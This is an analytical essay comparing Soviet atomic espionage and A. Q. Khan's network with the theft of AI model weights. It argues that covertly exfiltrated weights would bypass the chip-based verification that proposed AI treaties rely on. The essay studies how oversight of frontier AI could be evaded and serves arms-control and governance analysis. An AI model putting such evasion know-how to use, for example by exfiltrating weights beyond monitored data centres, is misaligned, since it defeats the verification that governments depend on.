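# Stolen Bomb Designs and Stolen AI Weights as Ways Around Arms Control

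## Two kinds of theft and the argument that compares them

In arms control, states agree to limit or give up certain weapons and to let others check that they have done so. Most of its history concerns nuclear weapons, but some researchers have recently proposed similar agreements for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Theft is a way around both kinds of agreement. A state that has promised not to build something, or that other states are trying to stop, can copy the work of a state that has already built it. Soviet spies copied American bomb designs in the 1940s, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later ran a network that sold designs and equipment abroad. A trained AI model is a computer file, so a thief may be able to copy the finished system itself. That could make theft a worse problem for a future AI treaty than it was for nuclear treaties.

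### Why inspectors count things

A promise between rivals is worth little unless each can catch the other cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as the processes and tools that give one party more confidence that another is keeping the rules, usually by detecting violations. What a country's physicists know is hard to check, because inspectors have no instrument for measuring knowledge and a set of drawings is easy to hide. Governments also resist letting foreigners read their secret papers, while letting them count canisters in a storeroom reveals much less.

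*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) covers the three main families of nuclear treaties, all of which rely on physical evidence. Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons track uranium and plutonium. The treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles and bombers, which satellites can photograph and inspectors can measure. Test bans depend on sensors that detect an explosion's acoustic waves and airborne particles. Baker also shows that reporting missiles base by base makes lying harder. If Russia has to report the number at every base, a visit to one base can expose a false report, whereas a false national total might go undetected until someone knew about most of the bases.

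The scarce part of a nuclear weapon is the fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that a bomb needs, so a state has to enrich it, typically by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. Plutonium builds up in the fuel of a running reactor, and a chemical plant must then separate it. Civil nuclear power uses much of the same equipment, and centrifuges that make reactor fuel can make bomb material after some rearrangement. Banning the technology outright would shut down an energy industry, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors it through safeguards, the inspections, measurements and records it uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The core of safeguards is material accountancy, which means checking that measured stocks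 match the records.

A weapon design, by contrast, consists of drawings, data and instructions for building a nuclear explosive, without the nuclear material. Baker gives two reasons why the IAEA concentrates on material and leaves designs largely alone. The first is that getting the material is the hardest step, while design and assembly are relatively simple. The second is that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2025) makes a similar argument about terrorists, saying that a group without state backing might manage to build a crude device from public information, so the main obstacle is access to material.

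### Weights, training and chips

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learns in training, which together with its code are enough to run it. A developer trains the model by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Inference means running the finished model to get outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Both training and inference run on specialised AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), in data centres. Training at the frontier needs many chips at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses "large-scale" to mean thousands of chips working for several months.

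An inspector can measure the isotopes in a uranium sample, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that there is no equivalent measurement for AI capability, because a test can show that a model is able to do something but can't prove that it is unable to. Most proposals therefore focus on chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons for this choice: outsiders can detect large concentrations of chips, suppliers can withhold them, inspectors can quantify what they do, and very few companies make them. Some steps of the chip supply chain depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these advantages, since anyone who has them can pass on a copy and keep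 the original.

This has led to a popular analogy between training a model and enriching uranium. Raw materials are made into chips, which turn data into a model, much as ore is mined and centrifuges turn it into something more dangerous. Each stage is slow, expensive and open to monitoring. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the analogy to argue for an international agency and an agreement on chips. Sastry and colleagues point out its limits, including that chips are not radioactive and so would be harder for border officials to find. Checking compliance with an AI agreement by tracking specialised chips and their uses is known as compute-based verification.

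As of December 2026, no treaty limiting training compute is in force, nor does one appear close. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September but reached no binding AI agreement, according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risk and attach extra duties to them, but it does not cap training compute.

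Nuclear arms control has decades of inspections behind it, while AI arms control so far consists only of proposals. The strictest come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. MIRI's model treaty, described in its *Summary* (2026), borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in its statement of purpose. It would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² FLOP and forbid any above 10²⁴, a tenth of the European figure. It would cover clusters as small as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that governments could constrain frontier development in ways that can be verified and audited. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates hardware-level mechanisms and finds that those best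 suited to a treaty mostly still need research or remain speculative, while those ready today would be of limited use for one.

### The argument

Weight theft means copying a model's weights without the owner's consent. Set beside the theft of a weapon design, it yields the following argument.

1. A stolen weapon design shortens a bomb program, but the thief must still make or obtain fissile material.
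2. Inspectors can track that material.
3. Stolen weights already contain the result of training.
4. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it.
5. A state can steal weights, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Therefore weight theft bypasses the step on which compute-based verification depends.

Much of the argument's force comes from where the scarce ingredient ends up. Plutonium goes into the bomb, so a thief who stole a finished weapon would take several kilograms of it, and the owner's accounts would show the loss. Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that an AI chip is more like a centrifuge than the uranium inside it. This matters for theft because a model contains none of the chips used to train it, so a spy can copy the weights and leave every chip in place. The owner would still have the model, and an inspector who came the next morning would find the chip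 count correct and the training logs in order.

The comparison sets the plans for one technology against the finished product of the other because those are what spies can copy. Nobody can duplicate a bomb by photographing it, so nuclear spies took designs and know-how, whereas a spy with access to an AI company's servers might take the weights, algorithmic insights about how to train a model well, or both. Those insights are the proper counterpart of a bomb design, and a thief who took only them would still need to find chips and train the model. But the treaty remains vulnerable because a spy could take the weights too. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), copying the weight files would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access, even though they may run to terabytes.

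Some of the premises are weaker than others. Inspectors can track fissile material at the plants a state has declared, but Iraq came close to a bomb in the early 1990s through plants it had kept secret. The more often that happens, the smaller the contrast with AI. The claim about computing power compares one training run with one running copy. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes a single cluster of a few GPUs. A government that wanted to serve a whole population, or to run an army of automated researchers, would need far more. Sastry and colleagues note that most of the industry's computing already goes to inference because there are so many users.

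The conclusion is also only that a thief gets past one checkpoint. Whether others remain depends on the treaty and on how much a state can do with a model that it did not build and may not know how to improve. Barnett's proposed treaty would prohibit training above a compute threshold and restrict research that could undermine that limit, but it would let everyone keep running existing models, on the assumption that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If a dangerous model were built anyway, inspectors would also have to monitor inference, even on clusters small enough to escape notice today.

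### Who has made the comparison

Writers on AI have been drawing lessons from atomic spies for some years, though at first they focused on the theft of ideas. A 2021 report on nuclear espionage and AI governance divided what the Soviet Union obtained into bomb designs and more concrete engineering data. It then considered how valuable similar information would be in AI, and added tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and that documents do not convey. Its main example was a good researcher's sense of which problems are promising. According to the report, the value of spying depends on the scaling hypothesis, the view that existing methods will produce transformative AI once developers make their models large enough. If the hypothesis is false and progress requires some clever idea, a spy who steals that idea gives the laggard nearly everything it needs. If it is true, the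 laggard mostly lacks hardware and the will to pay for it, which a spy cannot supply. Spying would then matter less, although engineering details and tacit knowledge might still be worth having.

This argument holds up well for stolen ideas, but it does not consider the theft of a trained model, for which the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. If capability comes from scale, as the scaling hypothesis holds, then each additional chip and month of training makes the file of weights more valuable but hardly any harder to copy. Stealing weights therefore becomes more dangerous, even though stealing ideas becomes less so. The omission probably mattered less in 2021 than it would now, because the best models then could do little that a government would have risked a spy for.

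*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. It reports the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that key insights would leak even from a project as secure as Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, and that rivals would therefore stay close behind.

Sastry and colleagues came closest to the argument above in an appendix on the uranium analogy. They wrote that nuclear history suggests having a weapon's design is often not enough to get the weapon, so a bad actor with scientific information would not seriously endanger the nonproliferation regime. They saw no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights, which would let a person with moderate expertise skip the computing that training requires. However, they were concerned with publication rather than theft. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) likewise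 noted that it is fairly easy to notice reactors and centrifuges moving across borders, while very little can be done about an openly released model. Other states can at least see that a model has been published. A secret theft gives one state the same shortcut and may leave the others relying on chip counts that no longer reflect what their rival has.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was concerned only with theft by states in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he described a model as a large file of numbers on a server and asked readers to imagine the Nazis with "an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made in Los Alamos". That image fits weights better than a comparison with blueprints, a word he reserved for algorithmic secrets. But he wrote that stealing a model of the time, such as GPT-4, would do little for China without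 the recipe behind it. He thought the algorithmic insights were arguably more urgent to protect, and worth as much as a computing cluster ten times larger or more. He was writing about the American lead over China and did not have a treaty in mind.

Barnett's 2026 paper discusses covert theft in the context of a compute treaty. Barnett considers weights that someone has "covertly exfiltrated" alongside weights that a developer has published, and judges it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster. Deleting the original would not solve the problem, because a government cannot currently prove to its rivals that every copy is gone. Barnett works at MIRI, as Scher and Thiergart did when they wrote their report, and an institute that wants training stopped has reason to stress how hard a finished model is to contain. Scher and Thiergart nonetheless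 reached a similar conclusion by studying verification. They thought one of the more promising ways to monitor inference was to keep the weights from ever leaving a closely watched data centre, which would no longer be possible once someone had stolen them.

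## Soviet atomic espionage and the time it saved

The Soviet bomb is a good test of the argument's first premise, that a thief with a stolen design still needs fissile material, because Soviet spies stole so much. They passed on about 10,000 pages of technical papers from the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime effort with Britain and Canada that built the first atomic bombs. By the end of 1945 the Soviet Union had the design of the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, but it did not explode its own bomb until 29 August 1949, more than three and a half years later.

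### What the spies passed on

The first important paper Soviet spies obtained was the MAUD Report, in which a committee of British physicists told their government in the summer of 1941 that an atomic bomb was possible. The report was in Moscow by October. The New York Review of Books quotes the historian David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is still the standard account, as saying that the source was "almost certainly" John Cairncross. Cairncross was secretary to Lord Hankey, who chaired the committee supervising the British work, and he saw the reports that came to Hankey's office.

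Most of what Moscow learned about the weapon itself came from Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British delegation, worked on theory there from August 1944 to June 1946. Theodore Hall, a junior physicist on the plutonium bomb, offered himself to Soviet intelligence while on leave in the autumn of 1944. Each sent Moscow the bomb's design. David Greenglass, an army machinist who made models of some of its parts, added sketches and a list of colleagues he thought might also be willing to spy.

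The spies also passed on much about how to make fissile material. Before Los Alamos, Fuchs had worked in New York on isotope separation, the step that enriches uranium. He was one of three Britons with complete access to that work, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. According to the same study, he gave away the theory behind the only separation method that the main American plant still used. The historian John Earl Haynes, in the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), describes two more sources on separation. Russell McNutt was an engineer with the firm designing the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and George Koval worked on radiation safety there.

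Allan Nunn May, a British physicist on the Canadian project, was a Soviet source on reactors. He handed over small samples of uranium and a general report on what he knew about atomic energy. The Joint Committee also counted Bruno Pontecorvo among the spies. He had worked on the Canadian reactor and fled to the Soviet Union in September 1950, but the committee had no proof that he had spied before then. If he told Moscow nothing until he arrived, he did not help build the first Soviet bomb, which had been tested a year earlier.

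Soviet spies stole information about working reactors as well as bomb designs, and that information could help produce plutonium in a way that a drawing of a bomb could not. The first premise therefore needs some adjustment.

Very little of this espionage was discovered in time to affect the Soviet program. Army security read mail and listened to telephone calls at Los Alamos, but according to Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, it caught none of the spies there. In Chicago, however, FBI agents saw Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, meeting a Soviet officer, and the army called Hiskey up and posted him to rural Canada for the rest of the war. British police arrested May in 1946, after a Soviet cipher clerk in Ottawa had defected with incriminating papers. American codebreakers identified Fuchs from old Soviet cables, and he confessed in January 1950. His description of his courier,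 Harry Gold, led the FBI to Gold in May and then to Greenglass in June. Hall had used a different courier. The FBI questioned him, but the government never charged him, and the public did not learn about him until the United States released the decoded cables in 1995.

A fourth spy at Los Alamos took even longer to identify. In *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, Klehr and Haynes (2019) named him as Oscar Seborer, an army technician, using a few dozen of the tens of thousands of pages that the FBI released in 2011. An informant had told the FBI about him by 1955, when Seborer was already living in East Germany under the name Smith. What he gave Moscow is still unknown. A 1947 Soviet intelligence message describes his group as hardly used, but he believed he would face execution if he went home, and Moscow gave him a medal in 1964.

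### Why Moscow wanted a second source

For much of the war the Soviet leadership did not trust the atomic intelligence it received. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, thought the reports from Britain were too good and might be a trap. The Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, quotes an intelligence officer's recollection that Beria expected the enemy to lure the Soviet Union into enormous spending on work with no future. The worry was reasonable. A fake design could have set a ruined country back by years, and Soviet scientists could not have exposed it by building the bomb, because they had no plutonium.

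Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, read the MAUD Report late in 1942 and concluded that very good physicists had written it. But the project stayed small. Holloway says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that in May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking for just 400 more people for the main laboratory. Stalin ordered a crash program on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima.

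A second spy made the first easier to trust because, as Haynes told the Nuclear Museum, a lone source may be exaggerating what he knows or working for the other side. Fuchs and Hall reported on the same bomb through different couriers, one as a senior theorist and the other as a junior scientist, and Greenglass saw it from the machine shop. The Americans would have had to control all three to plant a false design. Matching reports could not prove that the design would work, but the American test in July 1945 and the bombing of Nagasaki in August showed that it did. Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, decided to copy the American plutonium bomb because they had information about it and were under orders to be quick. They were also frightened. Soviet scientists later told a story that Beria had listed who would be shot or imprisoned if the test failed. Holloway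 doubts that the list existed, but he thinks the story gives a fair idea of how they saw their position.

The Soviets had several sources but still checked everything. Only Beria and Kurchatov saw all the intelligence. Kurchatov passed it to colleagues as suggestions for research, without saying where it came from, and acquired a reputation for remarkable intuition. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) describes how separate teams, with German scientists at their core, worked on the same problems to see whether the stolen answers were right. Beria still had doubts at the 1949 test. Shortly after the explosion, he drove over to a physicist who had been a Soviet observer at American tests three years earlier and asked him whether it had looked the same.

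The Soviets also had a public source, the Smyth Report, a book-length account of the Manhattan Project that the US government published on 12 August 1945. It left out the design of the weapon, but a careful reader could learn how big the effort had been and which methods of making fissile material were worth trying. The physicist Leo Szilard complained that it "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel". General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had been less worried, because he thought the real secrets lay in advanced technical detail. The report was useful to the Soviets partly because it was public. They could give it to thousands of engineers who weren't cleared to see stolen papers, and use their spies' reports to fill in what Groves had cut. How much time the report saved is unclear. The historian Barton Bernstein, writing with Schweber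 and colleagues, thinks too much of the Soviet project is still secret to say.

### How much time the theft saved

The first estimates came from American officials and were similar. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by between one and two years, according to a news report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Five months later the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Greenglass and May together had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. It reasoned that the American project would have been at least 18 months further along if the United States had known early in the war what Moscow knew by the end of 1945. This argument is weak because it uses a rich country with undamaged factories as a stand-in for a ruined one. The committee's list of spies was also wrong,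 since it left out Hall and included Pontecorvo.

Holloway had better evidence, because he interviewed people who had built the Soviet bomb, including Khariton, and twice visited their weapons laboratory. He wrote that the best estimates suggested the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. By that estimate, espionage saved between sixteen months and a little over three years. Kurchatov wrote during the war that espionage had let his researchers bypass many laborious stages of the work, which supports the idea that it saved time. Holloway thought it saved only a few years because Soviet physics was already strong. Between 1939 and 1941, Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had worked out the conditions for a chain reaction and estimated how much material a bomb would need, before the German invasion stopped them. Holloway also credits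 Soviet scientists with developing the hydrogen bomb independently.

The estimate is still a judgement and isn't based on a model of the project. Russia has released many more documents since the book came out, and Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that they would change some things in it but not the fundamental story.

Michael Gordin, a historian of science, used some of those later releases in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) and was more doubtful. His main Soviet evidence is a set of volumes from the Ministry of Atomic Energy, which are censored but fairly useful for the 1940s. In his account, the Soviets checked and rechecked the stolen data, then had to adapt it. A laboratory that repeats an experiment anyway may gain little from knowing the first result. Gordin thought it an open question whether espionage had saved the Soviets any time, but he was sure it had spared them a lot of uncertainty.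 Wellerstein also thinks the time saved is very hard to quantify, because the Soviets redid all the work.

Gordin does not offer an alternative to Holloway's date. In his reply to Schweber and colleagues, he says he resists counterfactual reasoning, so it would be wrong to treat him and Holloway as rival forecasters.

Gordin is right that checking the spies' information took effort, but it is hard to believe that the checking used up all the time the information had saved. Confirming an answer is usually quicker than finding it, and a team that knows what failed elsewhere can avoid it. The Americans had built three plants for enriching uranium, each with a different process, before they found that one process was far better than the others. Haynes emphasizes these dead ends, but his claim that the Soviets needed only a fraction of the American time, money and manpower is much harder to accept.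 The Americans took three and a half years, by Gordin's count in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and the Soviets took four from the start of their crash program. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project in 1951, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Holloway says that the Soviets, like the Americans, pursued every path. And although Fuchs had told the Soviets about the best way to enrich uranium, they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

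How much time the espionage saved depends largely on which part of the project was holding up the rest. Wellerstein argues that most of the work of making a nuclear weapon is making the fissile material, and that the Soviets had to work out most of that for themselves despite the spies. Gordin likewise says that they were slowed most by the shortage of uranium, the state of their heavy industry and the competing needs of the civilian economy. If plutonium was always going to be the last thing ready, a bomb design that arrived early would have gone unused until then. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, and the date slipped more than once. Without the stolen design, his physicists would have had the same four years to produce their own, and they might have done it. Some of the time saved may therefore have come from the papers on reactors, and from knowing early on which kind of bomb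 the reactors were for.

Espionage seems to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years, towards the low end of Holloway's range, though the evidence would also fit a smaller or larger figure. The newer archival work does not settle the question. The FBI files show that Seborer was also a spy, but not how much his information helped, and very little has come out of the archives of the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence agency that ran Koval and, at first, Fuchs.

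Saving even a year could matter. Stalin had turned down several North Korean requests to attack the South before he agreed in 1950. According to Haynes, Stalin gave the North Koreans three reasons for changing his mind: the communist victory in China, an American speech that left South Korea outside the area the United States would defend, and the Soviet bomb.

### Uranium and plutonium from 1945 to 1949

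While the Soviets were collecting papers, Groves was acquiring uranium through the Combined Development Trust, an organisation under his control that held 97 per cent of the world's known supply, most of it from the Belgian Congo. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its own uranium. It had some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia, and the mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia would not yield much.

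Kurchatov had already asked the United States for uranium during the war, requesting eight tons each of two uranium compounds under Lend-Lease, the American program of aid to its allies. Groves could not grant the request without helping a possible rival, but he feared that refusing would reveal the American project, so he sent a thousand pounds of uranium salts and two pounds of uranium metal. Stalin already knew about the project, and the shipment helped Kurchatov with his experiments.

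Germany provided much more. In May 1945 Khariton and another physicist found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Khariton later told Holloway that Kurchatov reckoned this had saved them a year in building their first experimental reactor. That is as much as the low end of Dean's estimate for everything Fuchs did, although saving a year on the reactor did not necessarily bring the bomb a year closer. American troops took another 1,000 tons out of what was to be the Soviet zone of Germany. Groves also had the air force bomb a uranium metal plant near Berlin, which alerted Soviet scientists to the importance of purifying uranium. Nikolaus Riehl, a leading figure in the German work on uranium metal, went to the Soviet Union and helped set up production there.

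The ore monopoly failed because uranium is not especially rare. Few people had looked for it before the war, when its main use was as a yellow pigment. In 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains in their part of Germany, and most of the uranium for the early project came from Eastern Europe. By 1951 about 200,000 people were mining it there. The experimental reactor started up in December 1946. Making plutonium in quantity was harder, and at one point problems forced the Soviets to shut down a reactor.

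The Soviets could make a bomb from highly enriched uranium or from plutonium. Enriched uranium allows a simple design that does not work with plutonium. The ore available to them was poor, and Gordin's book explains that separating enough bomb-grade uranium from it would have been slower and more expensive than using it to make plutonium. Without espionage, they might have put their effort into plutonium and discovered late that it needed a much more difficult design. Fuchs and Hall gave them a design that worked. They also warned them that the simple design would fail with plutonium, and Schweber and Wellerstein call this warning the most valuable information the two men supplied. Holloway says that if the Soviets had had enriched uranium sooner, their first bomb would have been the simpler uranium type.

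So the theft of designs affected how well the control of material worked. Scarce ore did hold the Soviets back, as the first premise predicts, but it hurt them most on the uranium route, and the spies helped them take the plutonium route. Stolen knowledge can change how much material a thief needs, or which kind. Similarly, stolen algorithmic insights might let a state train a model with fewer or poorer chips than inspectors had assumed.

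### How the West found out

Nobody was inspecting Soviet nuclear material when the bomb designs leaked. Governments did not set up the IAEA until 1957, and the American proposals of 1946 for international control of atomic energy had failed at the United Nations. Those proposals already relied on controlling materials more than secrets, partly because their drafters believed that the United States could control the supply of ore. The Soviet case therefore can't show whether safeguards would catch a state that has a stolen design and needs plutonium, but it can show how well a rival judged Soviet progress from outside, using ore estimates and whatever intelligence it could get.

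The Americans badly misjudged how long the Soviets would take to build a bomb. In November 1945 Groves told the Senate that they would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, and probably nearer 20. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said in 1946 that it would take five years, or until about 1951. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest date for a test and mid-1953 as the probable one. Gordin writes that part of the problem was that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1949.

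He also notes that the people with the most secret information tended to predict the latest dates for a Soviet bomb. Groves, unlike most of the others, knew how much of the world's known uranium he controlled. He was right that ore and industry would be the Soviets' main difficulty, but he underestimated how much Stalin could speed up the work by taking factories from Central and Eastern Europe and putting the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population. None of the estimates explicitly allowed for the spies, whose success was secret.

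The CIA had no agents inside the Soviet Union to correct these guesses. In 1949 it began training former Soviet citizens to parachute back in, but the Soviets arrested almost all of them immediately and shot them. Official Soviet statements didn't help either. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov hinted in November 1947 that how to build the bomb was no longer a secret, nearly two years before his country had one. The Soviet government then kept quiet after it tested its bomb.

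The Americans first detected signs of the test on 3 September 1949, five days after the explosion, when a weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up unusual radioactivity on its filter papers. It took more than two weeks to be sure of the source, though Gordin complained in Cabinet (2009) that popular accounts make the detection sound like checking an answering machine. The air force sent up more flights, a naval laboratory analysed rainwater, and the British took samples north of Scotland. On 19 September a panel that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, agreed that the particles came from an atomic bomb. That same month the CIA was still predicting that the Soviets would not have one before 1951.

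President Truman, who was reluctant to believe it, announced the Soviet test on 23 September. Air sampling had detected the bomb only because the Soviets had set it off, and by then they had already made the plutonium. No one could tell from the dust whose design it was. Fuchs was still working at Harwell, Britain's main atomic research laboratory, and did not confess for another four months.

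## The Khan network's sale of bomb designs and enrichment technology

A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a firm that helped make fuel for nuclear power stations, and in the 1970s he took home to Pakistan a method of enriching uranium, not a bomb design. The network he later ran sold that method abroad, along with the equipment to carry it out and, at least once, a weapon design. People who say that Khan "sold the bomb" conflate enrichment technology with weapon designs. A weapon design is useful to a buyer who already has fissile material, and enrichment technology lets the buyer produce that material.

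American officials worried about centrifuges long before Khan became known. Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant for a weapons program, though it would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* points out that Pakistan and Iran later got such help, Pakistan through theft and Iran from Pakistan.

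### Centrifuge designs from the Netherlands

Khan earned a doctorate in metallurgy in Belgium and in May 1972 joined FDO, an engineering firm in Amsterdam. FDO was a subcontractor to Urenco, the consortium through which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands enriched uranium for reactors. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he first visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting work. He had no official clearance to be there, but his employers let him visit many times. According to NonPro Archive's *Part 1* (2021), a misunderstanding also led FDO to give him secret Urenco documents he was not cleared to see, and he spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that Almelo was going to produce.

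The sources disagree about when Khan first aroused suspicion. According to the Carnegie Endowment's timeline, Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he arrived because he kept asking about technical matters outside his own work. NonPro Archive dates the first concerns to 1975 and finds no grounds for thinking he was collecting information for Pakistan before then. India tested its first nuclear device in May 1974, which would explain a change of purpose, although that is an inference.

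Khan's job at FDO ended in December 1975, and he soon became director of Pakistan's secret enrichment project at Kahuta, near Islamabad. The Washington Post reported in 1979 that he had left with lists of subcontractors and "probably blueprints for the plant", according to Mian (2007) in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*. The Dutch government sent a report on the affair to parliament on 29 February 1980, according to Hansard (1980). Its working group could not prove conclusively that Khan had deliberately kept secret data or given it to a foreign power, but thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained such information through him. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* complained that the published report was heavily censored and that the government was still playing the affair down. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but the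 conviction was later overturned, according to Expatica.

No surviving court judgment therefore establishes the theft, and the better evidence comes from the centrifuges. The first ones that Khan's network sold to Libya resembled Urenco's first model, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*, which drew on IAEA documents. Inspectors also found traces of enriched uranium on equipment in Libya. In 2005 Pakistan sent them some centrifuge parts for comparison, and the results supported Libya's claim that the traces had come from abroad with the equipment.

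The list of subcontractors may have mattered as much to Pakistan as the drawings. To build centrifuges from them, Pakistan needed thousands of precise parts, and Khan already knew which firms could make them. A state starting from nothing would have had to find those firms itself. One of Khan's suppliers was the Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner, who began dealing with him in the 1970s and provided key equipment for the Pakistani program.

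Pakistan obtained its bomb design separately from its enrichment technology. According to *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008), it got the plans for a warhead that China had tested in 1966 from the Chinese in the early 1980s. By then Khan had been working on enrichment for several years. Like the Soviet spies who passed on papers about reactors, he had brought home knowledge of how to make bomb material. Pakistan enriched its own uranium at Kahuta, so it did not have to smuggle in plutonium or enriched uranium.

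### What the network sold

Khan began by buying for Pakistan and later sold to others, using many of the same people. Mark Fitzpatrick edited a study of the network for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, and presented its findings to the US Congress. In *Nuclear Black Markets*, Fitzpatrick (2007) said the network was not a nuclear "Wal-Mart" because, as far as anyone knew, it had supplied only enrichment technology and the weapon designs that went with it. It did not sell reactors or plants for separating plutonium. But it could provide nearly everything a buyer needed for enrichment, which Fitzpatrick thought no other black-market supplier had managed.

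Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, count more than 50 key people in the Khan network, spread across several countries. The network supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea, and tried to supply Iraq and South Africa. Albright and Rietz believe that Khan dealt with Iran and Libya without his government's authority and exceeded that authority in dealing with North Korea. Khan confessed in 2004, then retracted his confession and claimed that he had followed orders, a claim they do not find credible. Many of the network's suppliers were ordinary engineering firms, which broke no law in some of the countries where they worked.

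Albright suggests that the weapon design was partly a sales incentive. The Chinese warhead plans carried no obvious sign of having come from Pakistan, so Khan could offer them to encourage customers to buy the more expensive centrifuges. No member of the network is known to have admitted this, but it made commercial sense, because a design could be copied for nothing and hardware orders were lucrative. At the Tinners' trial in 2012, judges presented evidence that the family had received 22.5 million Swiss francs from B. S. A. Tahir, Khan's right-hand man, for its share of the work. One order for 1,500 specialised valves was worth up to three million francs.

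### Libya's centrifuges and its unused bomb design

Libya is the clearest test of how useful a weapon design is on its own, because it had one and later opened its program to inspectors. Most of what follows comes from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), the agency's closing account of the case. The inspectors called a Libyan statement "consistent" with their findings if it fitted everything they knew, and "not inconsistent" if they had too little information to confirm it but nothing credible against it.

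Libya first tried to enrich uranium without Khan. A foreign expert worked with its technicians from the early 1980s until 1992, but they did not produce a working centrifuge. Khan met a senior Libyan official in January 1984 and offered to sell the technology. The official turned him down because Libya lacked the people and industry to use it.

Libya changed its mind a few years later. After meetings between 1989 and 1991, it bought information on the centrifuge model the IAEA calls the L-1, and in January 1991 it received some drawings and components but no complete machine. The Libyans felt they had overpaid. A UN embargo stopped the deal in 1992, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Libya had few papers from this period, so the IAEA could say only that Libya's account was not inconsistent with shipping records and information from members of the network.

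Libya went back to the network in 1995, and this time it bought centrifuges. In 1997 it received 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges and parts for another 200. It had tested one successfully by October 2000, and then began installing groups of 9, 19 and 64 machines. None of them was complete in April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons. Libya said it had used no nuclear material in the tests.

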